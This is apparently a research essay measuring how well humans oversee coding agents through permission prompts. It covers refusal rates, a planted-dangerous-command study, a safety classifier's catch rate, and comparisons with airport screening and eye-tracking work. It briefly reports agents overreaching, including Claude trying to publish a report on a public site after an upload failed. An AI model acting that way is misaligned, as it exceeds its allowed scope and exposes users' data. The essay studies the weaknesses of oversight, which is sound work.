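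People also refuse without reading. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) tested full-page browser warnings that a website might contain false information. All 20 participants who were shown the warnings noticed them, but 7 took them for warnings about a virus or a similar threat and quickly clicked back without reading the text. In a log, these 7 would look the same as people who read the warning and then turned back. Unread refusals are probably rarer with agents, because full-page warnings are designed to turn people back, while "yes" is the easy answer to an agent's prompt. But a user who remembers an instruction they forgot to give might still say no to whatever prompt is on the screen, just to interrupt the agent.

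The 3% may include dismissed prompts, which Claude Code also logs as rejections, but it's unclear from the August post whether they are counted. Anthropic notes that in sessions run through its developer kit, dismissals include stopping the agent while a request is waiting.

Both kinds of refusal fit into the model. Let *s* be the share of read prompts that users refuse for reasons other than a recognised problem, and *u* the share of unread prompts that they refuse. Then

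*refusal rate = r × (b × d + s) + (1 − r) × u*

Refusals that change the agent's direction (*s*) don't affect the lower bound on reading, provided the user read the prompt first, but they weaken any claim about safety. If users read every prompt and refuse 3% of them only to steer the agent, the data provide no evidence that they would recognise a dangerous command.

Unread refusals (*u*) do affect the lower bound. Users can't refuse more than all the prompts they read plus a share *u* of the rest, so

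*r ≥ (refusal rate − u) ÷ (1 − u)*

A 3% refusal rate shows only that users read at least about 2% of prompts, if they refuse 1% of the prompts they don't read. If they refuse 3% of unread prompts, they might not have read any.

These extra refusals can easily outnumber the ones that stop something bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants with the conventional prompt refused 45.0% of unsafe requests, but also 8.3% of legitimate ones. If people refused at those rates in ordinary work, where perhaps 1 request in 100 is unsafe, they would refuse 8.7% of all requests, and about 95% of those refusals would be of legitimate requests. Claude Code's users refuse less than that, and people in an experiment probably refuse more readily. Still, when unsafe requests are rare, even a low rate of refusing legitimate ones can account for most of the refusals in a log.

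### Why users reject so many plans

Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject, and takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more often. The difference could also arise because plans need rejecting more often.

In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a proposal, normally without editing the source code until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Users ordinarily request revisions through the last option, so the log will contain a rejection even when someone is broadly happy with the plan but wants the tests written first.

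Repeated revisions may inflate the figure further. If a user sends a plan back twice and approves the third version, the log may record two rejections and one approval for a single plan. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts each version separately. If it does, and users eventually approve every plan, 39% amounts to 64 rejections for every 100 approved plans. Anthropic explains that users can also open a plan in a text editor and change it before the agent proceeds. Users who do this must have read at least part of the plan, but the log may not record a rejection.

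Under the original assumptions, a 39% rejection rate proves that users read at least 39% of plans. That lower bound is much higher than the 3% for prompts, and it makes sense that people would read the document that sets the direction of the work. But the difference doesn't show that users read a larger share of plans than of prompts. If they read everything and recognise every problem, the rates differ only because 39% of plans and 3% of prompts deserve refusal.

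Much of the gap between prompts and plans probably exists because plans more often need revision. If closer reading explained the whole gap, prompts would have to deserve refusal as often as plans do, and readers would have to recognise the problems equally well in both. Users could then be reading at most 8% of prompts (3 ÷ 39), but at least 39% of prompts would have to deserve refusal, which is very hard to believe given the results from automated reviewers. Users may also read plans more closely, but we can't tell from the two percentages by how much.

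A company could separate the explanations by having independent reviewers, who don't know the user's decision, grade a random sample of plans and prompts against the user's original request. This would give an estimate of *b* for each and show whether users refuse bad ones more often than good ones. People who don't read can't tell the two apart, so the difference between the refusal rates, in percentage points, gives a minimum for *r* even if some users refuse without reading.

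The experiment on forbidden workflows provides the numbers for this calculation. With the conventional prompt, the difference was 37 points (45.0 minus 8.3). If nobody could identify the bad requests without reading them, participants must have read at least 37% of the requests. With the most developed prompt, the difference was 62 points.

A larger difference for plans than for prompts would be good evidence that users check plans more effectively, but it wouldn't prove that they read more of them, because plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give users the most information, while the common prompt for a single command shows one raw line. The company could learn more about reading by asking some users, just after they click, what the agent was about to do. Comments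 on rejected plans would also help. "Don't touch the database in step 4" shows that the user read step 4, but someone who hadn't opened the plan could write "also add a dark theme".

### When the approval rate changes

Between March and August, the refusal rate in Anthropic's posts fell from 7% to 3%. In the model, this drop could mean that users grew more careless and went from reading 50% of prompts to reading 21%, with 14% of the prompts they read deserving refusal throughout. It could equally mean that the agent improved, so that the share deserving refusal fell from 14% to 6% while users kept reading half the prompts. Anthropic released new models in those months, so some improvement is likely. Neither post describes its sample, so the company may also have counted different things on the two occasions.

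The set of people answering prompts was also changing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the setting as a research preview for users on its Team plan, with other business customers to follow within days. Anyone who switched to it stopped answering most prompts. The remaining users would refuse a larger share of prompts than before if the switchers were mainly people who had been approving everything, and a smaller share if they were mainly people who had tired of reading every prompt. Later versions of Claude Code offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on prompts for shell commands, so a user's last recorded answer can be an approval that removes them from later data.

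Users who keep approving actions themselves also stop seeing some prompts, usually because they have created allow-rules for routine commands. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts and refuses 7, then creates a rule that covers 50 commands they always approve. They will now refuse 7 of the remaining 50, so their refusal rate doubles from 7% to 14% even though they read and decide as before. Users could therefore be reading less even if the approval rate stays level as such rules spread.

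Rules that block actions have the opposite effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what it should have done. Participants who decided on every action themselves approved 40.3% of the prompts for those 7, compared with 46.1% for those who had an automated reviewer handling some of the work and 66.8% for those who had written their own rules in advance.

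That last figure is partly due to which actions still reached a prompt. The participants' rules had already blocked 31 of the 245 overreaching actions and allowed another 15, so participants were never asked about those 46. If they had been asked and had answered in line with their rules, they would have approved 60.4% of all 245. That accounts for about 6 of the 26 points between the groups. The other 20 may come from chance differences between groups of about 35 people, or participants who had written rules may have felt that the dangerous cases were taken care of. This is awkward for a product team, because the approval rate for the same seven actions changed so much with the permission system.

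A higher approval rate among experienced users is as ambiguous as their higher acceptance rate was with Cursor's agent. Some users do become careless: 33.6% of respondents to a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. To measure how much carelessness contributes to the higher approval rate, an analyst would have to follow the same users over several months and compare their answers to prompts that reviewers had graded as equally risky.

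In the same paper, published in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because a user may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. Some researchers are building permission systems that learn from users' past decisions and answer similar requests for them. If users read 10 of every 100 prompts, refuse 3 of those and approve the rest, they have read the request in 7 of the 97 cases they approve. A system trained on those approvals would learn mostly from the 90 that users gave without reading the request.

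## How often do users catch a dangerous action they are asked to approve?

A log of ordinary permission prompts doesn't show which approved actions users should have refused. Researchers can instead insert a clearly unacceptable action, called a planted test action, among ordinary ones and see whether the user refuses it. They know in advance that the user should refuse, so they can count any approval as a mistake. The catch rate is the share of planted test actions that users refuse.

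Every planted action deserves refusal, so *b* is 1 in the model used above for approval rates (*r × b × d*). That leaves the share of prompts that users read (*r*) and a reader's chance of recognising the problem (*d*):

*catch rate = r × d*

If users approved 97% of planted actions, as they do with ordinary prompts, nobody could put it down to the agent's good behaviour.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

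In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

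Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested the classifier that decides for the user in auto mode on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

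| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the classifier's catch rate. If either one's refusal had been enough to stop a command, the combined rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed and 15% of those that it blocked, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

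The software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. But he accepts the broader conclusion that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He asks for independent confirmation of a different claim in the same post, about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

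A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. The classifier raised very few false alarms in Anthropic's test on real tool calls, but the company doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Their catch rate of 13.6% shows they weren't refusing everything, but some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger.

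### What 13.6% says about reading

If testers approved everything they didn't read, at least 13.6% of them read the planted prompt. The share would be 13.6% if everyone who read it recognised the danger, and about 27% if only half did. If every tester read the prompt, only 13.6% recognised the danger. As with ordinary prompts, the minimum would be lower if testers refused some prompts without reading them. If they refused 3% of the prompts they didn't read, it would be about 11%.

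Testers could also recognise the danger and approve the command anyway, since wiping a disposable test environment does no harm. Let *a* be the chance that a tester who recognises the danger refuses the command. Then

*catch rate = r × d × a*

If 60% of testers read the prompt, half of those recognised the danger, and 45% of those who recognised it refused, the catch rate would be 13.5%. Most testers could therefore have read the prompt, even though 86% approved the action.

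The fall from 17% to 5% is potentially better evidence about attention. People don't forget what a dangerous command looks like during a session, so if the same testers became less likely to refuse one, they must have been reading less or caring less. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the study randomised how many prompts came before the planted command.

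Suppose the planted command appeared after a fixed time. Testers who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts by then, so they would make up most of the group that had answered 50 or more prompts. In an invented example, slow clickers catch 20% of planted commands and fast clickers catch 5%, and these rates stay constant throughout the session. An early group that was four-fifths slow clickers would catch 17%, and a late group of only fast clickers would catch 5%, even though nobody had grown tired. Randomising the position of the planted command would rule out this explanation, provided every session was long enough to reach the latest position.

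The testers' 13.6% catch rate is also hard to reconcile with the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. If 1 ordinary prompt in 100 deserved refusal and users caught 13.6% of those, they would refuse about 0.14% of all prompts for that reason, less than a twentieth of the actual rate. Either most real refusals only redirect the agent, or people are more careful in their own work than the testers were.

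### Would developers be more careful with their own files?

Users would probably check actions in their own projects more closely than the testers did. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that how closely they look depends on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and time pressure. The testers were working on an unfamiliar project and had nothing of their own to lose. If the vendor paid them per session, they also had a reason to finish quickly.

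Other features of the design may have made the danger easier to catch than it would be in ordinary work. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The dangerous command also replaced whatever the agent had asked for, so it may have been unrelated to the task, whereas real mistakes often arise from the task itself. In one incident at Anthropic, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, but a user waiting for the upload could easily have mistaken it for a sensible second attempt.

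Because each person had only one trial, the experiment also can't show whether some people catch dangerous commands more reliably than others. Perhaps 13.6% of people catch every one and the rest catch none. Or perhaps everyone has a 13.6% chance of catching each one, in which case a user who met ten would have a 77% chance of stopping at least one. In the first case, a company could train the people who never refuse, but in the second it would have to change something for everyone.

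Anthropic published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic commissioned the study and gives neither a full protocol nor the list of commands. The missing list matters because the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If most of the planted commands were of those kinds, the test suited the classifier, which might do less well on a command that is generally safe but contrary to what the user wants. It is also unclear how much the participants knew about shell commands. They are "professional testers" in the text of the post but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

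The classifier leads by 75 points, so it would still be ahead even if the comparison were quite biased. The 13.6% figure is less reliable, and it shouldn't be quoted as the catch rate of Claude Code's users.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use rather than in an artificial project. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a reversible action in the local workspace, 7 was something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

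Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose manual mode and auto mode had the same number of sessions, each had 63 seriously harmful ones, and the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions trigger more alarms, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged.

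Users also may have chosen their mode according to the risk. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who already worked that way would have had more opportunities for production-level harm in their manual sessions, however carefully they checked.

Even a fair comparison of the two modes wouldn't show how often users catch dangerous commands. If a user refuses one, the harm doesn't happen, so the 6.3% doesn't measure how many such commands users stopped. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under an allow-rule, without prompting the user. Still, the comparison suggests that manual approval fails in some serious cases.

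### Half of the overreach prompts approved

Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured how often people who don't work in software catch an agent's overreach. Yan recruited 113 participants online in the United States and paid them $10 each for a session of about 11 minutes. The agent, a simulated assistant, worked through a scripted day of email and calendar tasks, a trip to the airport and some evening tidying. The day's stated goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the other 7 were overreach. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

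Across the three permission systems in the study, participants explicitly approved 371 of the 745 overreach prompts they saw (49.8%). The table shows how much the approval rate varied by action.

| Overreach action | Approved by the 34 people who decided on every action | Approved across all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 90% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 49% |
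| Read private messages | 35% | 48% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 45% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 43% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 42% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 32% |

Some of these approvals were surely deliberate. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many people would be glad it did, so approving the call is weak evidence that they hadn't checked. It is harder to explain why a third or more approved permanently deleting a work file. Yan had asked participants beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. Those who then wrote their own rules received 56 prompts in total for overreach actions that the same participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, or they may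 not have been paying much attention.

In Yan's study, people who decided on every action refused 60% of the overreach but only 6% of the necessary actions. If nobody could tell the two kinds apart without reading, they must have read at least 54% of the prompts, by the reasoning used above for mixed good and bad requests. That minimum is much higher than any that Anthropic's experiment can establish for its testers. But Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, written in plain English about familiar subjects such as money and private messages. They also met an unwanted action in more than a third of their prompts, whereas a developer may approve dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

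Yan's study found no sign that showing users fewer harmless prompts made them more suspicious of the rest. In the second group, an automated reviewer let 8 necessary actions through and left participants with 10 prompts, 7 of them for overreach. These participants approved slightly more of the overreach than people who saw all 18 prompts, though the difference could easily be chance. Like Anthropic's testers, they had no real money or data at risk.

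### Planted weapons at airport checkpoints

Airports have used planted items in routine work for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that randomly showed baggage screeners fictional guns and similar items. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in relation to radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

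In this technique, called threat image projection, the system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records each added item as a hit or a miss.

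Real weapons are so rare that airports could hardly measure how often screeners catch them without planting fictional ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted items that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system aimed to put a fictional item in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew about it. Planting items also helps to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

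Scoring one person reliably takes many trials. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 items on average at this airport. Anthropic ran only one trial per tester, so its results can describe the group but can't identify careless individuals.

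Screeners who find more planted items also tend to find more real ones. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted items with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of finding the item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones, so a screener's score isn't their chance of catching a real threat.

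Planted items are often easier to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with planted items and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Typical examples were an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe and a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends a large library of planted items that resemble real ones.

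Screeners also get worse with time, though apparently not as quickly as Anthropic's testers. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload and then declined faster. Screeners at the airport in the four-year study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Their only task at the X-ray machine is also to look for weapons, whereas a developer's main task is to get the software written.

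### What a test inside a coding agent would need

A company could plant test actions in a real product, with its users' consent. Users would agree beforehand to receive occasional fictional prompts, but wouldn't know when. Each planted prompt would have to leave the user's work untouched:

1. The product holds back the agent's real request and displays the planted command in its place.
2. The user answers. Whatever the answer, nothing runs, the product stores no allow-rule, and the agent's model receives no refusal that might change its plans.
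3. With the command no longer on screen, the product asks the user what it would have done.
4. The product reveals the test and then displays the agent's real request for a separate decision.

The question in the third step would help separate *r* from *d*. If a user approved the command but can describe it, they read it and either missed the danger or didn't mind it. The reveal has to follow immediately, because a user who thinks the agent just tried to leak a password may start changing passwords or call the security team.

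The planted commands should come from mistakes that agents have made, and they should fit the project the user is working on. Otherwise users would learn to recognise the tests, as some screeners do. The product should also plant unusual but harmless commands, to show whether users can tell them from dangerous ones or refuse anything that looks odd. It should place each planted command at a random point in the session, to show whether the same users catch fewer as the session goes on.

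Measuring a catch rate for the whole group would disturb users very little. Planting one prompt for each of about 1,000 people gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, as in Anthropic's experiment. Scoring individuals would be far more intrusive. If the airport figure of 100 items applied here and 2.9% of prompts were planted, each user would have to answer about 3,450 prompts, which would take about 14 working weeks at 50 prompts a day. Planting that many would also make users more alert than usual, which is good for safety but bad for measuring their normal behaviour.

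Asking for consent would also bias the results, because careful people may be more willing to volunteer and anyone who expects a test may read more closely. The company could estimate the second effect by comparing how often volunteers refuse ordinary prompts before and after they join. Workers also can't easily decline a test their employer wants. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training. Developers who feared something similar would have good reason to watch for tests instead of real dangers, so the company should not share individual results with their managers.

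## Can the time before a click show that someone read?

Logs such as Claude Code's already include how long users take to answer permission prompts, so companies can measure this dwell time without planting test actions. A user who answers in half a second can't have read a long command in full. But a long dwell time doesn't show that the user read the command, because people leave prompts waiting for many reasons.

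### The shortest time it takes to read 40 words

To rule out reading, an analyst needs to know how fast people read. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) recorded the eye movements of programmers working with GitHub Copilot. When they looked at a token (a word, name or symbol in the code) only once, their eyes rested on it for 282 milliseconds on average. At one look per token, that is about 213 tokens a minute. If each word counts as one token, a 40-word prompt would take about 11 seconds to read.

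But 11 seconds is an average pace, and the analyst needs the pace of the fastest plausible reader, who skips short words and spends less time on the others. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, count a rest of the eye as a fixation only if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds. Suppose, generously, that a fast reader looks directly at only half the words and spends 200 milliseconds on each. Then

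*minimum reading time = words × share looked at × time per look = 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 seconds = 4 seconds*

A user who answers this prompt after two seconds has almost certainly not read all of it. In that time they could look directly at ten words, which may be enough to find the command's name and the file it changes.

The 4 seconds is a rough estimate. The share of words looked at is a guess, and the 200 milliseconds per fixation is a research convention. Some fixations are shorter, which would lower the estimate, but the calculation also leaves out the time needed to notice the prompt and press a key, which would raise it. I would treat two seconds as too fast for someone to have read the prompt, and I would not draw a conclusion from times between three and five seconds.

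Checking whether a user had time to read the prompt is too lenient a test for short commands. Zhong and colleagues give the example "python3 setup.py", two words that take less than half a second to read. A user who answers after one second had time to read the prompt but not to open the file the command runs, so they did not verify the action unless they already knew what was in the file.

### Familiar commands take less time

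A developer who approves the same test command 30 times a day recognises it at a glance. Suppose only five of the 40 words in the prompt normally change. Someone who knows this can read those five in one second, so an answer after two seconds no longer rules out a proper check. They could still miss a change in the other 35, which they assumed were the same.

The user may also have read the command before the timing started. The agent may have listed it in a plan a minute earlier, or the user may have typed it out and asked the agent to run it.

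An analyst could account for some of this by counting only words the user hasn't approved before. That requires the text of the commands, which Claude Code leaves out of its exported telemetry by default.

Users who answer faster as a session goes on may be recognising more commands, or they may have stopped looking. Salerno and colleagues review research on browser warnings and similar dialogues, which suggests that repeated exposure can reduce attention. Unfamiliar commands help separate the two explanations. If someone answers a new 40-word command as quickly as one they have approved 30 times, recognition can't explain the speed.

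### Why a long pause proves less

If a user spends five minutes studying a command before clicking, the log may show a dwell time of five minutes. It may show the same if they were reading email in another window or making coffee while the prompt was on the screen.

Running several agents at once also distorts the times. Suppose three agents ask for permission at the same moment and the user spends four seconds on each prompt in turn. The log will show dwell times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, so the last prompt appears to have received three times as much attention as the first, although the user spent the same time on each.

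The likelihood ratio introduced at the start measures how strongly a slow answer suggests that someone read the prompt. Suppose that everyone who reads the 40-word prompt takes more than four seconds, and that 30% of people who don't read it also take that long because they are busy elsewhere. A slow answer then has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, and an analyst who started at even odds would put the probability of reading at 77%. Among people who run several agents, perhaps 80% of those who don't read are slow to answer, which would lower the ratio to 1.25 and the probability to 56%.

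Companies could make the time before a click better evidence of reading by recording whether the prompt's window was in front and by leaving out time the user spends answering another prompt. They would still count time when the right window is open but the user is looking at their phone.

### Splitting response times into a fast and a slow group

A minimum reading time depends on assumptions about how people read, whereas a mixture model estimates a cutoff from the response times themselves. It treats them as coming from two groups with different typical times. Researchers developed this approach to study rapid guessing in tests. Someone who has run out of time, or doesn't care about the result, may take two seconds over a question that others work on for a minute. If enough people do this, a chart of the response times has one hump for the guesses and another for the serious attempts.

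The model describes how common each response time *t* is:

*f(t) = p × fast(t) + (1 − p) × slow(t)*

Here *p* is the share of responses in the fast group, while *fast(t)* and *slow(t)* describe how common the time *t* is within each group. A frequent choice for both is a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It suits response times because they can't be negative and a few are very long. A computer searches for the value of *p*, and for the centre and spread of each curve, that make the recorded times most probable. The analyst can then calculate, for any response,

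*probability that it belongs to the slow group = (1 − p) × slow(t) ÷ f(t)*

The natural cutoff is the time at which this probability is 50%.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, used this method to remove careless responses from a survey of developers who use coding agents. The median time in a pilot was 24 minutes, so the researchers began with a cutoff of half that, 12 minutes. Everyone recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, took longer than this. But the 379 remaining responses from social media and referrals seemed to form two groups. A mixture of two log-normal curves fitted their times much better than a single curve did, by 121 points on a score that penalises extra complexity. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group.

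Wu and colleagues therefore excluded responses from social media and referrals that took less than 13 minutes. That removed 251 of the 379, or about two thirds. The model's cutoff was close to their original 12 minutes, which is reassuring because they had chosen that figure without looking at these response times.

A good fit with two groups shows only that one log-normal curve describes the times badly, not what the people in either group were doing. After the time screening, Wu and colleagues had 210 responses left from both channels. They inspected 38 by hand and excluded seven. One of the seven had taken long enough to pass the screening, but it had identical ratings throughout five blocks of questions and a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text pasted from a chatbot.

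An analyst who applied the model to permission prompts would have the same trouble with the slow group. They couldn't label it "verified", because it could include people who read and understood the command, people who read it without understanding it, and people who were away from the screen. Researchers who study tests can at least look at the answers. On a question with four options, people who guess without reading should be right about a quarter of the time, and people who worked on it should do better. The analyst can't make this comparison for ordinary permission prompts, because they have no recorded correct answer.

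Prompts also vary in length, whereas a questionnaire is roughly the same for everyone. Suppose users read everything, and half of their prompts are short commands that take one second to read, while the other half are scripts that take 12 seconds. The model would split the prompts into two groups, and an analyst might conclude that users ignore half of them. Fitting the model separately to prompts of similar length would avoid this mistake.

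Comparing prompts of different lengths can also help, because people who read every word should take longer over longer prompts. If the median response time is the same for unfamiliar five-word and 40-word commands, most users probably aren't reading the long ones in full.

### What eye trackers add

Researchers can learn more about the slow group by recording where people look. The three eye-tracking studies described here concern code in an editor, so they are only indirect evidence about permission prompts. Two of them used early versions of Copilot, so their results are out of date for the product, though people's reading habits have probably changed less than the software.

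Al Madi asked 21 computer science students to write the game Minesweeper in Python. Each spent 20 minutes working with Copilot, 10 minutes typing while a human partner commented, and 10 minutes commenting while the partner typed. The eye-tracking results come from the 15 students with usable recordings. With Copilot, they looked at each token of code for an average total of 585 milliseconds. With a human partner, the average was 696 milliseconds when they typed and 664 when they commented. They also made fewer fixations per token with Copilot (2.10, against 2.38 and 2.33).

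Al Madi concludes that programmers pay less visual attention to Copilot's code, and observed some participants accepting suggestions with little or no inspection. But the students also tended to produce more code with Copilot. Adjusted for session length, they averaged 19 lines with Copilot, 11 when the student typed and 15 when the partner did. With more code to read in the same amount of time, a programmer will spend less time on each token, even if they are just as willing to read. Under either explanation, each piece of code gets less attention.

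*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured whether looking longer was associated with better results. The 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes per project to find and repair faults in Copilot's code in three Java projects. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about where it came from. Of those 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised Copilot wrote it.

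Participants who knew about Copilot spent an average of 254 seconds per project in fixations, compared with 207 seconds for the others. They repaired 57.7% of the faults, compared with 44.6%. Both differences are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the study was small and made many comparisons, so it is uncertain whether knowing helped.

Even the better group left about 42% of the faults unrepaired, although its members knew that their task was to find faults and looked at the material for more than four minutes per project. Some may have noticed a fault and run out of time to repair it, but the result still suggests that a slow response does not necessarily mean a successful check. The way participants divided their looking time between code and comments also had little relation to the share of faults they repaired (a correlation of 0.10).

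In the more recent study, Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Humans wrote all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how the two groups looked at it should come from the label. Salerno and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a gap between what reviewers intend and what they do.

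Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. For one complicated passage of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. For very short passages, it made little difference. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues found no change in the length of the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest that someone is reading line by line, and long jumps suggest scanning. Other participants said the label hadn't changed their approach, but they tended to give the labelled code some extra attention.

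Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly. I'm not sure the evidence shows that the review was no more thorough. Reading a passage twice, line by line, takes longer than reading it once, but the eyes make jumps of the same length, and most people would call the second reading more thorough. The researchers had put faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

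A similar study of permission prompts could estimate how many slow responses involve reading. Suppose that 70% of the responses in a log are slow, and that eye tracking of a comparable group shows that people look over the whole command in 60% of their slow responses. Users would then have looked over the whole command in about 42% of all cases (0.7 × 0.6), not counting familiar commands that they answered quickly. The share who understood the command would be smaller, because people can look at a line without taking it in. To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask users what the command does, or plant a dangerous one and see whether they approve it.

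### How long people take to answer agents

Searches of research preprints found no logs of how long people take to answer agents' prompts in everyday use, though companies may have released some elsewhere. The available figures come from experiments, where participants know researchers are studying their decisions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who decided on all 18 of a simulated assistant's actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds per prompt. The group with an automated reviewer answered only 10 prompts and spent 120 seconds, or 12 seconds per prompt, yet approved slightly more of the actions that went beyond the task. They may have been slower because most of the easy prompts were gone, leaving a larger share of hard ones. A company that removed routine prompts might likewise see its average time before a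 click rise without users reading any more closely.

The 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* took even longer. Each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. The researchers also asked the volunteers questions to test their understanding.

| What the prompt contained | Median time (seconds) | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Unsafe requests approved |
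|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 | 67.9% | 43.3% |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 | 81.7% | 24.2% |

With the short description, people took a median of 16 seconds, four times the minimum for reading 40 words, and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They probably had time to read the prompt, but it didn't contain the information they needed.

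Across the first three kinds of prompt, people took longer as they received more information, and they also made better decisions. But with the last kind, which arranged the facts around the consequence, people answered about five seconds faster than those who saw the facts as a log, without approving more unsafe requests. So if users start answering faster after a company redesigns its prompts, the reason may be that the prompts are clearer rather than that users are less careful.

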